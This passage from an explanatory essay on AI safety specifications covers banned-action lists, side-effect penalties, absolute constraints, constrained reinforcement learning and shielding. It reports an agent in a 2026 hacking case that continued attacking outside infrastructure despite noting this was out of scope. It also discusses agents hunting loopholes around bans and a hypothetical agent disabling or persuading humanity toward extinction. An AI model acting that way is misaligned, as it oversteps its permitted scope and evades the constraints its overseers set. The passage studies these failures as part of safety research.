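A more familiar approach is to list the things the agent must never do. Such a list is easy to read, and people can add to it after every accident.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a recent example. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

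A 2026 hacking case that concerned OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why this ranking matters. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents involved. The agent had noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its work, but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Under the Microsoft draft, the impossibility of the task would have been a reason to stop.

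The rule can do harm when it makes an agent stop partway through a task, such as transferring a hospital's patient records. A written ranking also only describes how a model should behave. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so nobody could know how reliably its models would follow it.

### Penalising lost options

A list requires its writers to know what is valuable. Penalties on side effects try to avoid this by discouraging the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed, the designers give the agent its real reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ. The auxiliary functions can be quite arbitrary. The agent doesn't pursue them, but keeps track of how well it could. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward it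 could still collect under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)).

The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The number λ sets how much weight this change gets relative to the task.

For example, a robot might have to carry a tool across a railway yard. It can go round a signal cabinet, or drive straight through it and arrive sooner. Its three auxiliary goals are to operate the signals, to be at the north gate and to be at the south gate. If it does nothing, it could collect 10, 5 and 5 points on these goals, or 20 in total.

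| Action | Reward for the task | Attainable: signals, north, south | Total change | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the cabinet | 6 | 10, 4, 6 | 2 | 6 − 10 × 2/20 = 5 |
| Drive through the cabinet | 8 | 0, 4, 6 | 12 | 8 − 10 × 12/20 = 2 |

The robot goes around the cabinet, although nobody told it to protect the cabinet. With λ below 4 it would drive through, and with λ above 60 it would stay where it is. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes gaining options as much as losing them, so it would also discourage the robot from taking the master keys to the yard.

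The method measures changes in what the agent can do rather than harm to people. If the robot knocked down a passer-by and none of its auxiliary goals involved that person, the penalty might be close to zero. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for an agent already driving a train. Großmann accepts that a related method, which preserves the ability to carry out future tasks, can reduce side effects in controlled settings, but considers it much harder to apply in an open society. One plausible reason is that almost any useful action there changes somebody's options.

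The penalty is also finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. If driving through the cabinet were worth 20 points instead of 8, it would score 14 after the penalty, and the robot would do it.

### Constraints that no benefit can outweigh

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training agents with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they might do. An agent that attempts mass murder might have correctly worked out that this is for the best, but it is much more likely that something has gone wrong with the agent. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a one in a billion chance that people would really want the agent to kill millions, and a one in a thousand chance that the agent is misaligned enough to want it anyway. If the agent does want it, the odds are a million to one that it is misaligned. A ban therefore gives up very little, because it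 would so rarely be a mistake.

Barrington also considers an agent whose calculations are correct. If the resources that keep a hundred humans happy could make a million artificial beings ten times happier, an agent that maximises well-being would want to replace us. Its designers could train it to believe, falsely, that humans are worth more than any number of such beings, but one false belief tends to lead to others. The agent might conclude that human DNA is what makes humans valuable, and fill the world with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings. An agent under an absolute constraint against killing can believe the truth about the artificial beings and still not kill anybody.

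In Barrington's model, every act has an expected deontic weight, which measures how badly the agent can expect to violate its duties by performing that act. The agent picks the act with the best deontic weight and uses expected value only to break ties. Taken literally, this rule would paralyse the agent, since even driving to the supermarket carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Barrington therefore has the agent round the expected deontic weight before comparing acts.

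Suppose each death the agent causes has a weight of −1 and the agent rounds expected weights to the nearest 0.1. A 1% risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take the risk if there is a good enough reason. A 1% risk of killing a hundred people has an expected weight of −1 and remains forbidden if a harmless alternative exists. If the agent ignored small probabilities instead, it would treat the two risks alike.

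The constraint applies to the risk the agent takes, whatever the outcome. Barrington's example is a drug that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Prescribing it is wrong even if the patient recovers.

### What a finite list leaves out

Sceptics doubt that any finite set of duties could guarantee human survival. People constantly find exceptions to moral rules, and each exception seems to need another rule. Großmann adds that the world changes after the rules are written. Help with a particular protein interaction may be harmless now but become dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar one. Großmann also rejects the reply that rules only have to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that people can recognise catastrophic risks in advance.

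Defenders of the hypothesis can agree that no finite list captures all of ethics. They only need a list that is sufficient for survival for a limited time, and the hearing analogy shows that sufficient conditions are sometimes much simpler than the subject they belong to. They also plan to look for gaps in the list. In the scheme that Kolly and Segerie describe, some language models would search for extreme situations that meet every requirement but still leave people unhappy, and humans would then amend the requirements. This procedure is sensible, but it can't prove that no gaps remain. Nobody has yet written down a candidate for Q that critics have failed to break, so for now the hypothesis is unproven, though its defenders have a plan for researching it.

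A related worry is that if a capable agent still wants what a ban was meant to prevent, it will choose the best remaining plan by its own standards, which will often resemble the forbidden one. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Suppose an agent at the junction rates a collision at 1.0, derailing a train at 0.99 and normal running at 0.9. If its designers forbid collisions, a Boltzmann optimiser with power k = 50 and equal starting chances for the other two outcomes will derail a train about 99% of the time. If they then forbid derailments, it will move on to its next choice. Barrington gives a grimmer example, in which an agent that may not kill people makes their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

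This differs from an ordinary omission because the agent is looking for the gap. A commenter on davidad's post made the same point about formal proofs, saying that any search for a plan that satisfies a theorem also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

One reply is to forbid outcomes instead of methods. A rule that the agent's actions may not injure anyone covers both derailments and collisions, so the agent can't switch to a similar plan that is equally bad. This is the main attraction of boundaries. davidad's plan adds a second protection by requiring the agent's policy to be acceptable under a range of world models, including the most pessimistic one. The hope is that any trick will lead to disaster in at least one of them. But the agent might still harm people in a way that no feature measures, such as by starving them without crossing a boundary.

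Another reply is to give the agent a reason to stop looking for loopholes, as the rule about failing a task in the Microsoft draft tries to do. An agent that has fully absorbed this rule doesn't treat a ban as an obstacle to get around. However, this requires changing the agent's motives, which brings back part of the alignment problem that the list of banned actions was supposed to avoid. A designer who can't count on such motives would do better to list the few things the agent may do and forbid everything else. This closes most loopholes but makes the agent far less useful.

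### When the duties themselves are dangerous

D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an agent might endanger people by obeying its duties as well as by evading them. Deontological theories base morality on duties and prohibitions, and most modern versions hold that causing harm is much worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. Suppose that harm counts four times as much, and that a typical life contains 100 units of pleasure and 30 units of pain. The pain then counts as 120 and outweighs the pleasure, so creating that person is wrong. An agent that accepted this reasoning would conclude that people should stop having children.

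D'Alessandro points out that the agent might do more than refuse to help with fertility treatment, because its duties may extend to its own future acts. If it foresees that people will use it to settle the galaxy and create 10²³ new beings, it may decide to disable the 10¹⁰ people alive now, as the smaller wrong. A more scrupulous agent, which would never commit one wrong to prevent another, could still persuade people to die out voluntarily. Even a superhumanly manipulative campaign would leave their Markov blankets intact, because persuasion reaches people through their eyes and ears.

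Other theories do no better. Some philosophers deny that numbers matter morally and would flip a weighted coin to decide whether to save a few people or many. D'Alessandro calculates that if the alternatives were human extinction and the loss of half the population, the coin would give extinction a one in three chance.

These arguments are a good reason not to give a powerful agent a complete moral theory and let it draw its own conclusions. They are weaker against a specification that forbids the bad outcomes directly. A rule such as "Do not disable or sterilise anybody" doesn't follow from any view about how harms compare with benefits, and nobody has to derive further duties from it. D'Alessandro agrees that safety should take priority over morality when the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible, partly because people can usually undo a safety measure but cannot undo extinction.

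Adding safety rules to a moral theory is not an easy fix, though. If the theory requires the agent to campaign against having children and the safety rules forbid such campaigning, D'Alessandro finds it unclear what the agent would do. This problem mostly disappears if the agent has no underlying moral theory, or if a wrapper enforces the rules from outside. D'Alessandro also suggests that a theory based on self-ownership, under which nobody may use or interfere with another person without consent, might avoid some of the trouble. Of the paper's theories, this is the closest to the boundary proposal. A familiar weakness is that it offers no clear grounds for stopping a hobbyist who builds a deadly virus in a garage before anyone has been infected.

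### Odd verdicts on small risks

Any absolute ban has to handle acts that only might cause harm. D'Alessandro observes that a ban on all acts with a nonzero risk of serious harm would forbid nearly everything. Banning only acts above a risk threshold lets the agent act, but if every option is above the threshold, the ban gives no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to extinction. Barrington's rounding solves this last problem, because −1,000 and −8 billion remain very different after rounding, but it has other awkward consequences.

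Barrington illustrates one of them with Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to, say, a thousand other deaths. If the chamber in line is empty, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. A 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so Ronnie compares the expected deaths and should pull the trigger, because that leads to 0.01 expected deaths instead of 10.

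Now suppose Ronnie can look into the chamber first. If he sees a bullet, pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber, which is forbidden. If he sees none, he has no reason to frighten her. He will not pull the trigger whatever he sees, but he should pull it if he doesn't look. So he has a reason not to look, which is worrying in an agent that people want to be well informed.

Barrington argues that the verdicts make sense for someone who believes in duties. With full knowledge, either a duty forbids the act or there is nothing to gain from it. Only uncertainty can make the risk small enough to permit the act while leaving a benefit possible. This is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but it is less reassuring to an engineer, who would have to make sure that the agent didn't avoid information to keep its options open.

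Rounding also allows an agent to split a large risk into small ones. If a 1% risk of killing someone rounds to zero, the agent could take a hundred such risks in a row and would more likely than not kill somebody. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance. Heck and colleagues' threshold ν avoids this problem because it limits the total risk. Somebody still has to choose ν, and D'Alessandro is right that any such number will seem arbitrary and sometimes too high or too low.

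### Safe agents in company

All of these specifications describe what one agent may do. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents can behave in ways that none of them should. The same applies to safety, as the railway junction shows. Suppose each switch now has its own agent, and each agent follows the rule "turn your train only if the other switch is set straight". If both switches are straight and both agents check at the same moment, both turn their trains. The trains crash, although each agent obeyed its rule and would have been safe if the other had done nothing.

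The experiments Großmann cites are suggestive. In one, Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisations achieved business goals better than single agents did, but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision. Großmann concedes that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies establish that safety training on individual models doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a group, but not that perfectly safe agents would fail together. The junction is better evidence for that stronger claim.

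The simple lock on the two switches would prevent this crash too, because its specification covers their combined state. Designers can often write a similar specification for a group of agents that one company runs. Großmann replies that this shifts the problem up a level, since the group then has to deal with other groups, people and institutions, and somebody has to establish safety again each time. Some of the harm Großmann has in mind comes from help that is acceptable in each instance. An agent might explain an unfamiliar computer system to a small group of hackers, interpret some logs and adapt a piece of code, and together these steps could make possible an attack that the group would otherwise have given up.

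davidad's features fare better here than rules for individual agents, because they describe what happens to the world, whoever causes it. But the allowance that scores only the agent's own contribution weakens this advantage. Suppose that two agents each put enough load on a power grid to black out a city on their own. Had either of them held back, the blackout would still have happened, so neither made a difference and both score zero. Scoring the two together would reveal the harm, but if they belong to rival companies, it isn't obvious who would do the scoring or have the authority to stop them.

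## Training an agent under safety constraints

Once people have decided what to forbid, they can try to train the agent to avoid it. They don't have to write down how the world works, because the agent learns from experience which actions lead to forbidden outcomes. The drawback is that the agent has to cause some of those outcomes while it learns.

### A reward and a limit

The standard framework is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost function to the usual reward function. The cost function scores harm, for instance 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else. If J_R(π) is the total reward to expect from a policy π, and J_C(π) is the total cost to expect, the problem is to

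maximise J_R(π) over all policies π with J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that people choose. The railway doesn't have to say how many punctual trains make up for a crash, only how many crashes it will tolerate.

At the junction with the worn track, sending both trains straight was worth 0.891 with a 1% risk of a crash, and the detour, turning train 2, was worth 0.7 with no risk. If the limit is one crash in a thousand decisions, the best permitted policy is to send both trains straight one time in ten, at random, and turn train 2 otherwise. This policy has an expected value of 0.719 and causes an average of one crash per thousand decisions. In a constrained MDP, the best policy takes as much risk as the limit allows whenever more risk would increase the expected reward.

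### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

A simpler idea is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward for every crash. Going straight is then worth 0.891 − 0.01λ, and the detour is still worth 0.7. The two are equal at λ = 19.1, so with a penalty of 20 the agent always takes the detour, but with a penalty of 19 it always goes straight and crashes ten times as often as the railway allows. If passengers on train 2 start to mind the delay more, so that the detour is worth only 0.6, the threshold rises to 29.1 and an agent trained with a penalty of 20 always goes straight.

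Choosing the penalty is also difficult in larger problems. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot spent far too long outside the safe region, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The right penalty also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest penalty tested that still left agents with over 75% of their unpenalised reward. It was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two more.

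*Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints, argues that the underlying problem with a penalty is that it sets a trade-off, when people have a limit in mind. Someone who sets a crash penalty of 20 can't tell from that number how often the agent will crash. They have to train an agent to find out, and train another if the crash rate isn't what they wanted.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

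Lagrangian methods search for the penalty during training. They replace the constrained problem with

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)].

For each λ, the inner part finds the policy with the best score, and the outer part picks the λ that makes this best score lowest. At the junction, the best score is 0.891 − 0.009λ while going straight scores higher, and 0.7 + 0.001λ once the detour does. The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the minimum is where they meet, at λ = 19.1. The score there is 0.719, which is also what the best permitted policy earns.

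In practice the agent and the penalty improve in turns. The documentation for SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives typical settings in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*: a cost limit of 25 per episode, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate η of 0.035. (An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.) Suppose the latest episodes cost 50 each. One round of training goes like this:

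1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes while the program records rewards and costs.
2. The program compares the average cost with the limit and finds an excess of 25.
3. It updates the penalty by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), which gives 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876.
4. For each action, it estimates how much more reward (A_R) and how much more cost (A_C) the action brings than the policy's average in that state. It combines them into the score (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
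5. It makes actions with positive scores more likely and actions with negative scores less likely, and returns to step 1.

Consider a shortcut past a hazard with A_R = 2 and A_C = 3. Under the old λ its score was about 2, so training would have encouraged it. Under the new one the score is −0.33, and training discourages it. (SafePO smooths the third step, so its λ would really rise more slowly.)

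An adaptive λ lets designers state the limit in units they understand, but someone still has to tune the starting λ and the learning rate. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for another library, OmniSafe, warns that setting these values too high can leave the agent with little reward, while setting them too low can lead to violations.

λ also doesn't settle easily. A junction agent that switches at once to whichever policy the current λ favours raises λ by 0.009η in each round it goes straight and lowers it by 0.001η in each round it takes the detour. Near λ = 19.1, it therefore goes straight in about one round out of ten. Averaged over all of training, its crash rate equals the limit, but each individual policy either crashes at ten times the limit or is needlessly cautious. Real agents change more gradually, which softens the swings.

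The penalty weight λ keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, so it peaks just when the agent no longer needs a higher penalty. This delay makes the swings worse. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) borrows a remedy from industrial control, making λ depend on the accumulated excess, the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and tightens the limit gradually, starting from the agent's initial cost.

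They measured what share of training the agents spent over the limit, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on two simulated tasks. With the ordinary Lagrangian update, the share was 68% on one task and 81% on the other. The 2020 remedy reduced this to 62% and 72%. The new one brought it much lower, to 42% and 47%, but that is still nearly half of training.

### Constrained policy optimisation

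Achiam and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by keeping every intermediate policy close to the cost limit. In each round, their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), considers only policies that choose actions much as the current one does. It estimates their rewards and costs from recent data, without carrying over a penalty from the previous round, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy qualifies, it takes the step that reduces cost fastest, regardless of reward.

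They proved that, if each round solves this problem exactly, the next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can raise the expected cost in any state. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. Yet an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every single step only reaches a discounted total of 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

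CPO did better in the original experiments than the theory guaranteed. It usually kept the cost close to the limit, while an adaptive penalty often let it go over. But the rounds that ignore reward cause problems when the limit is zero, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong showed in *SB-TRPO* (2025). Suppose an agent can enter a railway yard, where one switch setting is safe and the other causes a collision. The agent should enter and choose the safe setting. But while it still sometimes chooses the wrong one, staying out is the quickest way to reduce the cost, so CPO can train it to avoid the yard rather than to choose the safe setting.

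Later researchers pursued the same aim with simpler or different methods. Some algorithms, such as FOCOPS and CUP, make similar updates with less computation, and others add a penalty that grows as the agent nears the limit. Lagrangian methods have become the most common choice when the agent has no model of its environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). One reason is that a programmer can add λ to almost any existing algorithm in a few lines, whereas CPO is harder to implement. Lagrangian methods were also safer than CPO and its relatives in the *GUARD* benchmark (2023), though they tended to earn less reward.

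### What an average hides

All the methods so far limit an expected cost. Suppose a company runs a fleet of delivery robots and sets the limit at 0.01 catastrophes per episode. A fleet that suffers 100 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes has met that limit. To expect no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes, the company would have to set the limit at 0.0001.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. In the usual definition of a constrained MDP, later costs count for less, just as later rewards do. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a robot certain to cause a catastrophe at that step would satisfy the limit of 0.01. Designers can avoid this by counting costs at full weight over a fixed number of steps.

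An average also gives little information about how the harm is spread. The table shows three fleets, each with 10,000 episodes. We assume the records reflect the true risks.

| Record | Average injuries per episode | Episodes with any injury | Injuries in the worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes with 1 injury each | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 1 episode with 100 injuries | 0.01 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 50 episodes with 10 injuries each | 0.05 | 0.5% | 10 |

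The first two fleets satisfy an expected-cost constraint of 0.01. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event, whatever its size. If at most 0.5% of episodes may involve an injury, only the second and third fleets pass. A worst-case constraint applies to every possible episode, so if no episode may injure more than five people, only the first fleet passes. Some designers compromise by limiting the average number of injuries over the worst 1% of episodes. That average is 5 for the third fleet and 1 for each of the others, so limiting it still doesn't distinguish a hundred minor accidents from one disaster.

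*Saute RL* (2022) reports the same thing in trained agents. On a simulated driving task, one method that limited the average cost of the worst episodes reduced the mean cost to 1.02, but the highest-cost 1% of episodes still reached 39 or more. Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, had a mean cost of 0.22 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes. The remaining episodes must therefore have had an average cost of at least 22.

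The choice matters less when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero means violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues argue that this is the right target when a violation would be catastrophic. But it is awkward for Lagrangian methods because the measured cost can't fall below zero, so λ can never decrease. An agent that starts with too high a penalty therefore stays overly cautious.

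### Mistakes made while learning

Safe exploration means avoiding harm while the agent is still trying things out. The methods above don't achieve it, because an agent that learns only from experience can't know that an action causes crashes until it has crashed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its constraints while λ is still adapting.

Rare disasters also give the algorithm little to learn from. Suppose the limit is 0.01 catastrophes per episode and the agent's true rate is 0.05. A batch of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no catastrophe. When that happens, the algorithm estimates a rate of zero, which is below the limit, and lowers the penalty.

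New skills can also bring new dangers. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged robot with an adaptive penalty stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round. Then it learned to run and rose sharply above the limit before the penalty could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty prevented violations in simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

Most researchers deal with this by training in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody. Wagner and colleagues assume this too and consider only the finished policy. If the agent has to learn in the real world, designers can shield it during training. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods, by contrast, cannot provably guarantee safety at any time.

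### How often trained agents break their limits

Most recent comparisons use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots steer around hazards or run without exceeding a speed limit. The most useful one for judging Lagrangian methods is *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), which does not promote a new algorithm. It reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks, each with two cost limits, and compares the ordinary adaptive λ, the 2020 remedy and the best fixed λ from a sweep of 25 values.

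At the end of training, the average cost over ten runs exceeded the limit in four of the 16 combinations of task and limit with the ordinary update, seven with the 2020 remedy and seven with the fixed penalty. Some of these excesses were trivial, such as 25.4 against a limit of 25. The worst was on a navigation task with a limit of 10, where agents trained with the 2020 remedy averaged 27.5. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of that remedy, without the part that reacts to how fast the cost is changing, so its poor results may be due more to tuning than to the idea itself.

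A stricter limit reduced reward much more on some tasks than on others. With the ordinary update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the average reward on that navigation task from 22.8 to 6.6. The same change made almost no difference on another task. Testing an algorithm at a single limit can therefore make it look as if safety constraints barely reduce reward or eliminate most of it.

Wagner and colleagues set the limit at zero and compared their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven tasks, with five runs each. SB-TRPO asks each update for only part of the largest possible reduction in cost, so it can keep improving the reward as well. These are the results for six of the methods on a task where a robot has to reach goals among many hazards:

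| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| PPO with adaptive λ | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO (a relative of PPO) with adaptive λ | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO (a variant of CPO) | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

Every gain in safety reduced reward, and the safest agents were useless at the task. Even those agents exceeded a limit of zero in about one episode in eight. On easier tasks, several methods stayed within the limit in at least 99% of episodes.

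The newest results are more encouraging. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) train the agent to estimate how likely its current course is to lead to a violation. When the change that would increase reward conflicts with the change that would reduce this risk, their algorithm removes the part of each that works against the other. On a similar navigation task, it violated the constraint in 4.9% of episodes, compared with 50% for CPO and 47% for PPO with an adaptive λ, and it earned the most reward of the eight methods tested. On a racing-car task, it had the fewest violations, at 4.5%, but three other methods earned more reward. Hao and colleagues were testing their own algorithm, and their figures aren't directly comparable with Wagner and colleagues' because the tasks differ in difficulty.

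### When conditions change

A policy that meets its limit in training can exceed it when conditions change, because J_C is an average over the situations that the training environment produced. Suppose 5% of training episodes took place in fog, and the agent crashed in a fifth of those and never otherwise. Its average is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 crashes per episode, which just meets a limit of 0.01. In a month of constant fog, the same policy will crash in one episode out of five on average.

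The environment can also respond differently from how it did in training. Hao and colleagues tested agents on an emergency-braking problem, in which a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. Their agent stopped safely from all 15 starting positions, and its costs averaged about 1% above the theoretical optimum. But its learned estimate of where braking becomes too late was less accurate in situations it had rarely met. For example, a car might train only on dry roads, where it can slow by 4 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second it needs 50 metres to stop, so it may learn to wait until it is 50 metres from the obstacle before braking. Training would not have penalised it for braking that late, but on a wet road that halves its braking power, it would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second.

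Wagner and colleagues recommend using safeguards after training, even with their own algorithm. The textbook gives similar advice for physical systems, which often need protection both during training and in use.

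## How a shield is computed and how it intervenes

A trained agent may still break its safety limits, so a shield enforces them separately, whatever the agent has learned. The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). It starts from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that includes everything the environment might do that affects safety. A program computes in advance which actions in each situation keep it possible to stay safe forever. While the agent is running, the shield only has to look up these actions.

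### Working backwards from the drop

Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is a drop, and the specification forbids only entering that cell. Cell 1 is ice, and the robot slides from there into cell 0 whichever way it tries to move. Cell 4 ends at a wall, so a robot that tries to move right from there stays in place.

A rule that looked one step ahead would let the robot walk from cell 2 to cell 1, since cell 1 is not forbidden, and the robot would then be certain to fall. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point about a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The program therefore works backwards from the disaster. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure as repeated elimination:

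1. Remove every forbidden state.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead to a state that is already gone.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

| Cell | Moving left leads to | Moving right leads to | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Removed at once, as forbidden |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Removed next, because both moves lead to 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stays, because moving right is safe |
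| 3 | 2 | 4 | Stays |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Stays |

The remaining cells, 2 to 4, form the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can always stay safe. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. In this corridor, it blocks only the step left from cell 2. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the time the elimination takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

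The word "might" in step 2 makes the method very cautious. Suppose the floor of cells 2 to 4 is damp, and one attempt in a million to move right sends the robot left instead. Both moves from cell 2 might now lead to the ice, so the method removes cell 2. It then removes cell 3 for the same reason, then cell 4, and no shield exists. Probabilistic shields, which tolerate a stated amount of risk, avoid this problem.

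### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules depend on what has already happened. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' test worlds, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, where G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The formula G(a → X b), for example, requires b to hold one step after every a.

A program translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram with finitely many states that records just enough of the past to detect a violation. For the bomb rule, the automaton only has to count how many steps in a row the robot has spent on a bomb. This translation works for safety properties but not for a requirement like "the parcel eventually arrives", because no finite delay proves that the parcel will never arrive.

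The program then pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the abstraction. If cell 4 of the corridor contains a bomb, the pairs include "cell 4, one step so far" and "cell 4, two steps so far". If the robot tries to move right from cell 4, the wall stops it and it stays on the bomb, so the shield allows that move after one step there and blocks it after two.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat these pairs as positions in a game. An opponent chooses what the environment does, within the limits of the abstraction, and the agent's side chooses the actions. The agent's side loses if play ever reaches a forbidden position. The same elimination procedure finds the positions from which the agent's side can always avoid losing.

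Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Half of that last rule reads

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

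The game for the tank has 602 positions. Solving it gives a shield that enforces two limits not written in the specification. The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve could add 6 litres in three seconds while nobody draws water, and any level above 99 litres is a violation in the model. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because after the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

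The agent's own task is to save energy, and it has to learn by trial and error how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield does not take energy use into account.

### Offering a list or replacing a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. In cell 2 of the corridor, the list contains only "right". A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

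A pre-shield lets the agent pick whichever safe action it expects to be best. It requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, but the action it substitutes may be a poor one. To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

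Replacing actions can also interfere with an agent's learning. Suppose the robot in cell 2 chooses "left", the post-shield moves it right, and it earns a reward in cell 3. If the learning algorithm credits the reward to "left", the robot will learn to expect a reward for walking towards the ice. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice.

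Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the robot to learn about the blocked action, "left". The designers can penalize "left", so that the robot learns to avoid it without ever having fallen. Or they can give "left" the same reward as the replacement action, in which case it may become part of the robot's best policy. This does no harm while the shield is on, but without the shield the robot would walk onto the ice. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy has no unsafe choices, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training in both cases.

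Later work supports keeping the shield on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) applied the shield less and less often until it was off. These agents committed far fewer violations than agents that had never had a shield, but they still committed some. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains why: the guarantee applies to the actions that come out of the shield, not to the policy behind it. The paper's method alternates between improving the policy at its task and training it to imitate the corrected actions, to make the policy itself safer.

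### Two guarantees and a condition for learning

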